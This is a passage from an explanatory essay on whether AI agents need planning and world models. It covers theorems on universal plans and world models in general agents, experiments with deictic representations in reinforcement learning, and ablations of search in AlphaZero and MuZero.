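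Jonsson and Bäckström describe a related result that Bart Selman proved in 1994. Under a similar assumption, there is a goal in the blocks world for which no small and fast universal plan always finds the *shortest* sequence of moves. Blockhead doesn't conflict with this result, because its solutions need not be the shortest. Jonsson and Bäckström's own theorem covers problems for which no such plan can always find a solution of any length.

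### What this means for learned policies

A trained network that does a fixed amount of computation per move is small and fast in the everyday sense, but the theorem concerns how size and time grow as problems get larger, so it places no limit on one network playing on one size of board. The theorem rules out success on *every* solvable instance, but training aims for the weaker goal of a high average reward over the situations the policy meets. A policy that fails on one instance in a thousand can still have an excellent average, and the hardest instances may rarely come up. The theorem therefore leaves the sufficiency claim open for typical instances of a task, and only experiments can show whether a policy handles them.

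Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively, because if an algorithm can find shortest plans in polynomial time for some class of problems, then an efficient universal plan exists for that class. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström later looked for other ways around the theorem. They allowed the plan to make random choices, accepted a small chance of error, and considered only problems in which the agent can undo every action. The blocks world and the Tower of Hanoi are such problems under suitable descriptions. For these, there is a small and fast universal plan in which the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal, and gives up after a set number of steps.

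Each step of the random walk is quick, but the walk may need a great many. By the simplest estimate, a problem with only ten facts, and so at most 1,024 states, could need more than five billion steps before the agent can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the goal is unreachable. Tighter estimates exist for some cases, but the number of steps remains exponential in general. Completeness is therefore a much weaker property than competence. A learned policy has to do far better than a random walk, and it can do so only by exploiting regularities in its task.

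The proof also suggests that policies without search are most likely to fail when a move cannot be undone and its consequences appear much later and depend on many details at once. One remedy is more computation before each move, since a universal plan can be complete if the time limit is removed. This fits Ginsberg's view that agents that can use extra thinking time differ in a real way from agents that cannot.

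### A world model inside the policy

A policy might act well without search and still depend on a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the policy of any sufficiently general agent contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. They contrast this with Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently without learning another one.

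Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then eventually another, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states, with a route from each to every other, and its rules do not change;
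- there are at least two actions;
- the agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random;
- for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

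|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. With n = 1,001, it is within about 0.02. The estimate can be accurate even if the agent fails most of the time, provided that the agent achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on deep enough goals. For rare events, though, a small absolute error can still be large compared with the event's probability.

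The observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a robot on an icy floor tries to step right and succeeds with probability 0.7. The observer asks it to make ten attempts and to commit, with its first action, to one of two outcomes, either that at most r attempts succeed or that more than r do. When r is 6, an optimal agent bets on more than six successes, which has a probability of 65 per cent. When r is 7, it bets on at most seven, which has a probability of 62 per cent. The observer infers from this switch that the chance of success is about 0.7, and can get a finer estimate by using more attempts. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the odds are close, which makes the switching point less precise. The observer repeats the procedure for every state, action and next state, and so reconstructs the whole model without looking inside the agent.

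The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve on the next step. Such an agent has to select the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for a myopic agent implies nothing about the size of these probabilities.

Many of the policies that matter to the dispute about situated action also fall outside the theorem, because they don't accept arbitrary goals. Pengi always had the same aims, and a chess policy always plays to win, so an observer cannot offer them the bets. The theorem applies more naturally to systems that competently follow a wide range of instructions.

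Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The reconstructed models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average over the test goals and allows the agent to choose at random.

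### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent need not use the model that an observer can extract from it. An agent could consist of a vast table with the right action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could calculate all the transition probabilities from its choices, but the agent itself would only look up entries and never predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this point, saying they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *General agents contain world models* is therefore a more accurate title than *General agents need world models*, which Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) used for another version of the paper. *Math for AI safety* (2026) goes further and notes that the theorem leaves open "how, or whether" the agent represents the model internally.

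Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system. If the term includes any information from which an observer could derive predictions, the theorem refutes the no-model claim for general agents. But Agre and Chapman denied that an agent needs to build a model and reason with it, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs to do this.

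Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so whatever an observer can learn from the policy must also be present in that activity. But this information could be scattered across the responses to thousands of different goals, and the network might never combine it to make any one decision.

Ginsberg's arithmetic suggests a better reply. Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No real agent could store a separate response to each, and working out responses from one shared model would take less memory. But the proof uses only n of these goals for each transition, and an agent could store its bets on those in fairly little memory. The argument from size is therefore persuasive for agents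 that handle a huge variety of goals, but passing the observer's test would not by itself show that an agent is one of them.

Cifuentes also shows that the test goals require little skill. He extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state. In his proof, an agent can do as well as possible by placing its bet and then moving entirely at random, because it will eventually make the required number of attempts and there is no penalty for being slow. Only the bet requires knowledge, since the agent must judge which outcome is more probable. The theorem is therefore less surprising than it first appears, because an agent that always bets well on the results of an action must in some sense have information about those results. Cifuentes adds that the extended result might fail if speed mattered, as it did in Pengo.

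Nayebi's results concern an agent's memory, so they show more about what must be inside it. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it has just seen someone either lock or unlock. The door looks the same in both cases, but a push opens it 10 per cent of the time in the first and 90 per cent in the second. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must make the same bet on whether a push will work, so across the two cases it will be right only half the time. A robot that remembers what it saw will be right 90 per cent of the time. Nayebi's theorem generalises this by showing that an agent that does well must store differently in memory any histories that call for opposite, confident predictions. The photocopier's help system went wrong because it lacked such a memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines what an agent's memory has to encode, rather than what its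 policy reveals.

This requirement applies to real internal states, so it partly answers the objection. But it doesn't show that the agent simulates the future, because the robot would need to remember only a single bit, "locked" or "unlocked". Pengi's markers were a similarly simple form of memory. Nayebi also says that an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, reach a similar conclusion about the environment itself. They proved that if a suboptimal, deterministic agent responds only to the current state and goal, its relative performance becomes arbitrarily bad on some sufficiently deep goal. Because such an agent cannot realistically be assumed to be equally competent at every depth, they instead test an agent on goals that isolate one transition at a time. Where the agent does well, its choices yield an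 accurate estimate of that transition's probability. Where it does not, an observer can construct a wrong model of the environment that still makes the agent's behaviour look sensible. The method needs a reliable estimate of the true probability beforehand, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to discover how an unknown environment works.

Lu and colleagues had an agent plan its way around a maze using an explicit but incomplete model. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went in circles when it had to write on the paper. It could unlock the door without a correct model of the rest of the maze, much as Blockhead could dig out a block without knowing what was on top of it.

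## Experiments that gave reinforcement learners a situated representation

Chapman thought that learning from practice might fix Pengi's worst faults, and he had already tried to build a program that learned this way. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes WOMBAT, which he wrote in 1987 to learn a video game called Robots. The player moves around a 20-by-20 grid while robots move straight towards them. Robots that collide destroy each other and leave a heap of junk, which destroys any robot that walks into it. The player can also teleport to a random square, but dies if something is already there.

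WOMBAT combined a neural network that learned from the outcomes of games with a search through possible moves. After an hour of training, the network played no better than chance. Chapman noticed that its code contained constants tuned for another task, and that a colleague's network had needed several hundred thousand trials to play this game at all well, even with an expert's moves to copy. He expected his own network to need at least ten times as many trials, and gave up.

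Chapman wanted the search to yield general rules, so once WOMBAT had found the right move, it would leave out of the rule any squares that didn't affect that move. A year later, he became convinced that there are hardly any such squares, because an extra robot might trap the player, or crash into another robot and open an escape. This is a problem for the deictic claim, since an exact rule for Robots has to cover nearly the whole board, whereas Blockhead could ignore most of the blocks. But Chapman played by rules of thumb, such as luring two robots into each other, and a few markers might be enough for those.

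### Learning with two markers

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, gave a reinforcement learner markers like Pengi's. Their agent controls a simulated robot that moves coloured blocks. An action marker determines which block the robot grasps or where it puts one down, and an attention marker is used only to gather information. The agent receives 20 bits of input, most of which describe the two marked objects, so it perceives almost nothing about unmarked blocks. Twelve of its 14 actions only move a marker, so it has to learn where to look as well as what to do.

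Whitehead and Ballard found that this arrangement disrupts Q-learning, the method used on the grid earlier. They blamed perceptual aliasing, their term for different situations producing the same input. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards and must decide whether to back up. The answer depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which it can't see.

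Aliasing can ruin learning even when two situations that look the same to the agent call for the same action. Whitehead and Ballard's example amounts to a corridor of seven squares with a goal at the right-hand end, so the agent should always move right. However, it can't tell the third square from the sixth. With the grid's reward of 10 and discount factor of 0.9, the third square is worth 6.56 and the sixth 9, but the agent has only one estimate for both, which settles at about 7.08 if it keeps moving right.

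On the fourth square, the agent is one move from the third and two moves from the sixth. Turning back therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 7.08 = 6.37, and going on only 0.9² × 7.08 = 5.74, so the agent turns back. Whitehead and Ballard showed that a learner in this position abandons the best policy even if it starts with it, and then switches between policies without settling on one.

An engineer could program an agent to always move right, and the two identical squares would not cause it any problems. A representation can therefore be good enough for acting but still prevent learning.

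Whitehead and Ballard dealt with ambiguous inputs by having the agent look around before each physical action and by changing the learning rule so that those inputs did not distort its estimates. They also faced a circular problem, since the agent must attend to the right blocks to learn the task, but must know something about the task to identify them. Their agent got round this by learning from easy starting positions first and giving up on any that took too long. It learned a simple block-moving task, but the method relies on actions having fully predictable effects. Finney (2003) objected in *Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the method works by avoiding ambiguous views, which many tasks may require an agent to pass through.

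*Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) addresses the related problem of finding which parts of a large input matter. Its G algorithm starts by treating all situations alike and keeps statistics on the rewards that follow. If one part of the input, such as whether the robot's hand is full, makes a significant difference to reward, G splits the situations into groups by that part. It then looks for further splits within each group, building a tree. In one domain, G reliably found the best policy, while a neural network failed under every combination of settings Chapman and Kaelbling tried. But in those problems G could work from the current input alone, whereas a learner that sees the world through a few markers often needs memory.

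### Deictic and ordinary representations on the same task

In 2002, Finney, Gardiol, Kaelbling and colleagues reported a systematic comparison in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*. They expected deictic representation to help. They trained agents to pick up a green block that had a red block on top of it. Three immovable blocks formed the table, and a second version of the task added a blue block as a distraction.

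The agent with the ordinary representation observed each block's colour, its position and the name of the block underneath it. The experimenters shuffled the names before each trial, so block 4 might be green in one trial and part of the table in the next. The agent therefore had to relearn the same thing for each way of naming the blocks.

The deictic agents had a focus, which worked like a gaze, and a spare marker for remembering a place. One version observed only the colour of the block in focus, whether that block was in the hand, and whether the spare marker was next to it. The other also observed the block under the spare marker. Both could shift the focus by one block, jump it to a block of a given colour, or move either the focus or the spare marker to the other's position. They could pick up only the block in focus.

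In theory, the deictic agents had a large advantage because their inputs had only 512 or 4,096 values, however many blocks there were. The ordinary input had about 10 billion values, or 3 trillion with the blue block, although many of these could never occur.

Finney and colleagues trained each kind of agent with neural networks and with a modified version of the G algorithm. They gave the deictic agents a short record of their recent observations and actions. After every 200 training steps, they paused learning and measured the agent's reward over 100 steps, relative to the maximum possible with its representation.

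With neural networks, the ordinary agent learned best. The blue block should have favoured the deictic agents, whose input did not grow, but they did even worse than before. With G, they learned faster at first, but never did as well as the ordinary agent with neural networks. (The ordinary agent got nowhere with G.)

### Why the markers made learning harder

Suppose a deictic agent has a red block in focus and its hand is empty. If the red block is on the green one, the agent should pick it up. If the agent has already put the red block on the table, it should look for the green one. The two situations can look identical, so the agent needs memory. If it has just shifted its focus up from the green block, the red block must be on the green one. But if it was looking at the table and then shifted its focus to the colour red, its last two observations fit either situation. Finney and colleagues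 concluded that no history, however long, would resolve every such case.

An agent can settle the matter by looking, but it has to learn to look. Its record of past glances is informative only once it looks around sensibly, and it needs informative records to learn how to do that. This is Whitehead and Ballard's circular problem again. The record also caused a problem with G, because the agent can reach the same view by many sequences of glances. G tended to grow a separate branch for each sequence and learn each one from scratch, until the trees reached the size limit.

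The agent's attention moves caused further difficulty. In *Learning with Deictic Representation*, a longer account of the experiments, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) had agents act at random and counted the steps until they picked up the green block. As blue blocks were added, the count rose much faster for the deictic agent. Neither giving the ordinary agent a longer task nor removing two of the deictic agent's 12 actions eliminated the difference.

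The difference disappeared when the researchers also changed the pick-up action, so that it took the top block of the stack in focus instead of the exact block in focus. Before this change, one random shift of focus could make the next pick-up fail. Afterwards, the agent could succeed without memory. It could look at the green block and pick up whatever was on top of its stack. If its hand was full, it could look at the table, put the block down and start again. With the new actions and neural networks, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the ordinary agent with five blocks, and slightly faster with six.

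The finding that deictic representation makes learning worse therefore depends on the actions that come with it. Finney and colleagues were still dissatisfied, because they had improved the deictic agents' learning by making their actions depend less on the focus of attention, and that dependence had made the idea attractive. The experiments were also small, with two arrangements of blocks and five or ten runs of each. They can't rule out an advantage for deictic representation in a world with hundreds of objects, where an ordinary representation would become unmanageable. Finney and colleagues did not think either representation would work in the long run.

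Finney found that a longer record helped the deictic agents. Those that succeeded tended to look at the red block, pick it up, shift focus sideways, put it down, look at the green block and pick that up. But they chose each step mostly from the step before, and Finney noted that they would have been unable to recover if something had put the red block back. They had learned something close to the blind execution that Agre criticised in planners.

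She also described a more robust policy, in which the agent looks at the green block and then tries to shift its focus up. If it now sees red, there is a block to remove, and if it still sees green, the block is clear. This takes two more steps, but it works even after the goblin has interfered. The representation therefore allowed a properly situated policy, but training did little to favor it, since every extra step reduced the reward and there was no goblin during training.

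Finney and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, that the agent learn a model of how the world changes, including the parts it cannot currently see. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a situated agent needs no model. Blockhead needed none because Chapman had written a routine that always kept its markers in useful places. An agent that has not yet learned such a routine may need a model to keep track of whatever its markers are not on.

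### Pointing at every possible target

Later work in robotics had more success by removing the need to steer attention. Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri's *Deictic Image Mapping* (2018) trained a robot arm to pick up objects and put them down. The program takes a picture of the whole table. For each place where the hand could go, it cuts out a small patch centred on that place and rotated to match the hand's angle. A neural network estimates the value of picking up or putting down at each patch, and the robot takes the option with the highest estimate. An empty space with a disc to its right looks the same wherever it is on the table, so what the network learns about one such space applies to all of them. This is the kind of generalisation that Agre and Chapman had hoped for.

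In the simplest test, an agent had to pick up one of two discs on a grid and put it next to the other. A standard deep Q-learning agent, which chose among numbered grid positions, took longer to learn as the grid grew. On a 5-by-5 grid, the deictic agent learned considerably faster with the same training settings.

In a harder test, the agents had to line up two blocks, choosing from about 26,900 possible actions, and both worked up to the task in eight stages. By the fourth stage the standard agent was getting almost no reward, so the experimenters stopped it. The deictic agent did well in all eight. The two agents' training settings differed slightly in this test, so the representation may not explain the whole gap. Platt and colleagues also trained agents in simulation and ran them on a real robot, which stacked four cubes in 84 per cent of trials and put a cube into a previously unseen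 mug in 94 per cent. A separate motion planner computed the arm's path, so these results support the deictic claim but do not show that the robot could act without planning.

Platt and colleagues proved that the best policy for the patches is also the best policy for the original task if the patch contains everything that determines what happens to the hand, and the reward can be worked out from the patches and the state of the hand. These conditions exclude the harmful kind of aliasing. They are reasonable for picking up a cube, since what matters is right beside the hand. The method is poorly suited to tasks where the right move depends on something far away, as it often does in Robots.

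Inputs centred on the agent, such as a first-person view, are common in deep reinforcement learning. So are attention layers, which give more weight to the parts of the input that matter to the current computation. An attention layer performs some of the functions of a marker, but it can weigh every part of the input at once, so the agent doesn't have to use a move to look. The popularity of these designs is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, because engineers may choose them for other reasons. For example, a camera mounted on a robot provides a first-person view by default.

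The deictic claim therefore holds for learning when a designer has chosen what the agent should point at and the agent can see everything its choice of action depends on. The claim is doubtful when the agent must also learn where to look, because even with five blocks the added difficulty outweighed the benefit of a smaller input. Finney remained convinced that learners in complex worlds would need a way to restrict their input to what the task requires, and thought they would have to learn to look around for information missing from that input.

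## What planning contributes in AlphaZero and MuZero

WOMBAT, the program Chapman gave up on in 1987, paired a neural network with a search through possible moves. Thirty years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got a similar pairing to work in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. Because AlphaZero's network and search are separate parts, researchers can turn off the search in training, in play or in both, and measure the effect.

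### One search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network, whose parameters are written θ, takes a board position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities are already a policy, so a program could play by always choosing the most probable move. AlphaZero instead uses them to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move leading to another position.

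The search runs in rounds called simulations. In each one, the program starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring move from each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the new value to the running average for every move along the path. Older versions of the method evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it, hence the name "Monte Carlo", but AlphaZero uses the network's value estimate, v.

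Silver and colleagues describe the score only in words. The paper on AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, gives this formula for a very similar search:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the network's probability for that move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum covers all the moves b available in s. The factor c is 1.25 + log((Σ_b N(s, b) + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 in small searches. The first term favours moves with high average values so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has tried few times. When it is the opponent's turn, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it mostly searches the most damaging replies.

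Suppose a player has two legal moves, and the network gives 0.7 to capturing a pawn and 0.3 to retreating. For simplicity, values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and Q starts at 0 for untried moves. The position just after the capture has a value of 0.6, but the opponent has a strong reply, and every position after that reply has a value of 0.1. Every position after the retreat has a value of 0.6. The first five simulations go as follows.

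| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of retreat | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Capture | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.038 | 0.375 | Capture | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.530 | Capture | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 0.650 | Retreat | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.704 | 0.975 | Retreat | 0.6 |

The two moves tie at the first simulation, and in this example the network's preference breaks the tie in favor of the capture. By the fourth simulation, the capture's average has fallen to 0.27 and the search switches to the retreat. After ten simulations, it has tried the capture four times and the retreat six times, so the network's 70–30 preference for the capture has become a 60–40 preference for the retreat. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move in training, and with the same values the capture would receive only about 50 of them.

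In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to these visits, and in competition it plays the most visited move. It searches again after the opponent replies, so it plans before every move but, like the look-ahead agent on the grid, never executes a stored sequence. Its world model is the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. The search needs them to determine where each move leads, which moves are legal and when the game is over.

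### Training the network to imitate the search

The visit counts also provide a target for the network. In the example, the target π is 0.4 for the capture and 0.6 for the retreat. When the game ends, its result z provides a target for the value estimate. Training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the middle term penalises probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last discourages large parameters. The middle term is 0.87 for the network in the example and would fall to 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the visit counts.

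A network trained this way would favor the retreat from the start, so the next search could use its simulations on finer questions. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this cycle by its usual name, expert iteration. Search improves on the network's policy, and the network learns to imitate the result.

This is amortized planning, in which the computation used for search during training is spread over all the moves the network makes later. For chess, training used 800 simulations for each move of 44 million games. Afterwards, the network can propose a move in a single pass, like a lookup in one of Schoppers's caches.

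The network imitates search imperfectly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They collected puzzles where the right move ranked first partway through the network but not in its final output. In 97 per cent of these, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move it chose. Looking one move ahead and comparing the two positions would therefore have favoured the right move.

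### Planning with a learned model

MuZero plays without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. Given a hidden state and a possible action, g predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function f predicts move probabilities and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search can therefore look k steps ahead without running the game itself.

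The program trains these functions on stretches of actual play. It feeds g the actions the agent took over five steps, then adjusts all three functions together so that predicted rewards match the real ones, predicted values match later results, and move probabilities match the search's visit counts.

MuZero's training does not require the hidden state to resemble the game. The hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board or screen, so it could omit the colour of a maze's walls if that colour does not affect the score. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position, and its search can continue past the end of a game. The model still worked well enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. MuZero also beat R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

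MuZero supports Chapman's complaint that world models are full of irrelevant detail, but it doesn't support the claim that no model is needed, since it still predicts what its actions will lead to. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the detail MuZero leaves out matters by training it to predict its observations as well, in five tasks. With this added training, MuZero generally began to improve sooner, but its final performance hardly changed.

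### How accurate the learned model is

A more serious limitation is that MuZero's model is accurate mainly for actions MuZero already tends to take. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned. Predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew further ahead and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

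He and his colleagues then had the agents search without guidance from the policy, treating all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, to isolate what the model contributed. This search had some success at balancing the pole but failed completely at landing and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, search did better than the policy alone at balancing and landing, though by much less than it did with a perfect model. In Breakout, search couldn't beat the policy.

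MuZero's policy saves time by pointing the search at good moves, and it also keeps the search where the model is reliable. This weakens a common argument for planning, that an agent with a model can work out what to do in situations it has never met. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the model's main benefit may be to give the network a richer way of computing values and policies, which would make MuZero less of a planner than its design implies. However, they tested only small tasks, not the board games.

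In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches lasting about 0.1 seconds, then allowed it up to 10 seconds per move. Its play kept improving with longer searches and matched AlphaZero's, even though MuZero searched with a learned model and AlphaZero used the real rules. The policy and value estimates guided these searches, so this result is compatible with He and colleagues' findings.

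### More search, less search and none

Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score across the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and dipped. It still performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy alone. By Ginsberg's test of whether extra thinking time helps, MuZero's play is clearly cognitive in Go but only marginally so in Atari.

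Search during training, by contrast, made a large difference in Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of the network on the game by Q-learning, with no search in training or play. It learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score, about the same as R2D2's. In their main comparison, R2D2 scored about 42,000 on the game and MuZero about 243,000. But MuZero learned to play effectively even with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions.

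Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects more carefully. Search can help MuZero in three ways: it supplies the targets that the network imitates, it chooses the moves during training and so determines which situations the network learns from, and it chooses the moves in the final test. They trained agents with different combinations on eight tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a double pendulum and balances it. The table gives the scores of agents that played the final test without search, on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero.

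| Task | Search for targets | Search for training moves | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
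| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

An agent that learned only from looking one step ahead, and chose all its moves without search, had a median score of 46.7. Using search during training, both to learn and to choose moves, raised the median to 90.3. Using it in the final test as well added only 9.7 points, bringing the median to 100. Most of the benefit therefore came from planning during training, except in Acrobot and Go. Without search in the test, the agent's win rate in Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, fell from 72 to 40 per cent.

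Outside Go, these figures may exaggerate how much search helps in the test. The agents without search sampled actions from the network's probabilities, whereas the full MuZero came to choose the most visited action almost every time. Some of the gap could be due to that randomness.

Deep search was often unnecessary. Agents whose training searches went only two moves deep still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Giving trained agents 625 simulations per move, far more than they had trained with, lowered their median score by 4.7 points. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that ignored the policy and examined every move in turn. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator of the game. They attributed this to unreliable value estimates for positions that the policy would normally avoid.

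Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps agents in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and lowered them beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what training on such mazes would have achieved. On the small grid, a corrected model was enough because the look-ahead agent could follow every route to the end. A search that stops early needs both an accurate model and good estimates of the value of the positions where it stops.

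### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

More recent work confirms that the value of planning while acting varies by task. *MODIP* (2026) describes a system for controlling simulated robots in which a planner generates the experience that improves the policy. On the Walker2d and Hopper tasks, the policy did almost as well alone as with the planner. On a running task and two kitchen tasks, removing the planner substantially worsened performance.

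*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports a test that bears on He and colleagues' suggestion about richer representations. Agents that had learned a model but didn't plan with it performed about as well as model-free agents. So in this system, at least, the model was useful because the agent planned with it. The benefit of planning levelled off once the planner considered about ten candidates.

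Training on search results also works when the network evaluates actions instead of proposing them. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a robot-control model proposes several actions, and a second network, trained partly on tree searches, picks one. On a navigation benchmark, the system succeeded 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.8 per cent when trained without the search data. On a household benchmark, success rose from 42.8 per cent without the second network to 45.4 per cent with a quarter of the search data and 57.2 per cent with all of it. So most of the navigation skill didn't depend on search data, but more search data made the evaluator better.

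Several groups have asked whether a program needs search during training to play well. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate the value of each move directly instead of searching as AlphaZero does. They made learning stable by changing the policy gradually and keeping it somewhat random. Across five board games, including 9×9 Go and a small version of chess, their method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods.

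In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) replaced tree search during training with a one-move lookahead. They used games such as Connect Four, for which a solver can compute the true value of every position. Their network's values were more accurate than those of the AlphaZero they trained for comparison, and its play was competitive with much less computation. Their agent still plans, because it uses the rules to work out the result of each move, but it looks only one move ahead. Deeper search still helped turn accurate values into strong moves.

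*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy trained without planning. Generals.io is a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. The policy learned only from wins and losses in games against itself, for seven days on four graphics processors, and then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The program Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), reverses the order of amortized planning by learning the board game Stratego through self-play without search, then using search to refine its moves when it plays.

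### Whether planning in training counts against situated action

MuZero's policy can act well without planning, but it learned from data that planning produced. One response is that this defeats the sufficiency claim. The situated-action researchers wanted to explain skilled activity without appealing to plans, but search chose the moves the policy learned from and supplied the answers it learned to imitate. On this view, the policy is a record of earlier planning, like the engineer's overnight list of moves on the grid. Hamrick and colleagues found that removing most of the planning from training cut the median score from 90.3 to 46.7, which supports this response.

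The other response is that people can learn a skill by planning and later exercise it without planning. Someone new to a city might plan their walk to work on a map, and a month later walk there without thinking about the route. This fits Dreyfus's account of skill and is compatible with Suchman's view of plans.

The second response is right about the sufficiency claim, which concerns what an agent does when it acts. But a policy that depends on earlier planning cannot show that skill is possible without planning. Showing that requires policies like the one for Generals.io, which suggests that whether training needs a planner depends on the game and the learning method.

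Planning can remain useful even after a policy becomes skilled. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search improved MuZero's play by a wide margin throughout training, so the policy never played as well as the search it was imitating. In Ms. Pacman the margin was much smaller. Even a policy that matched the search might still be planning. Training rewards the network for predicting the outcome of a search, however it computes the prediction, and it might do so by running a smaller search internally.

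## How well game-playing networks do without search

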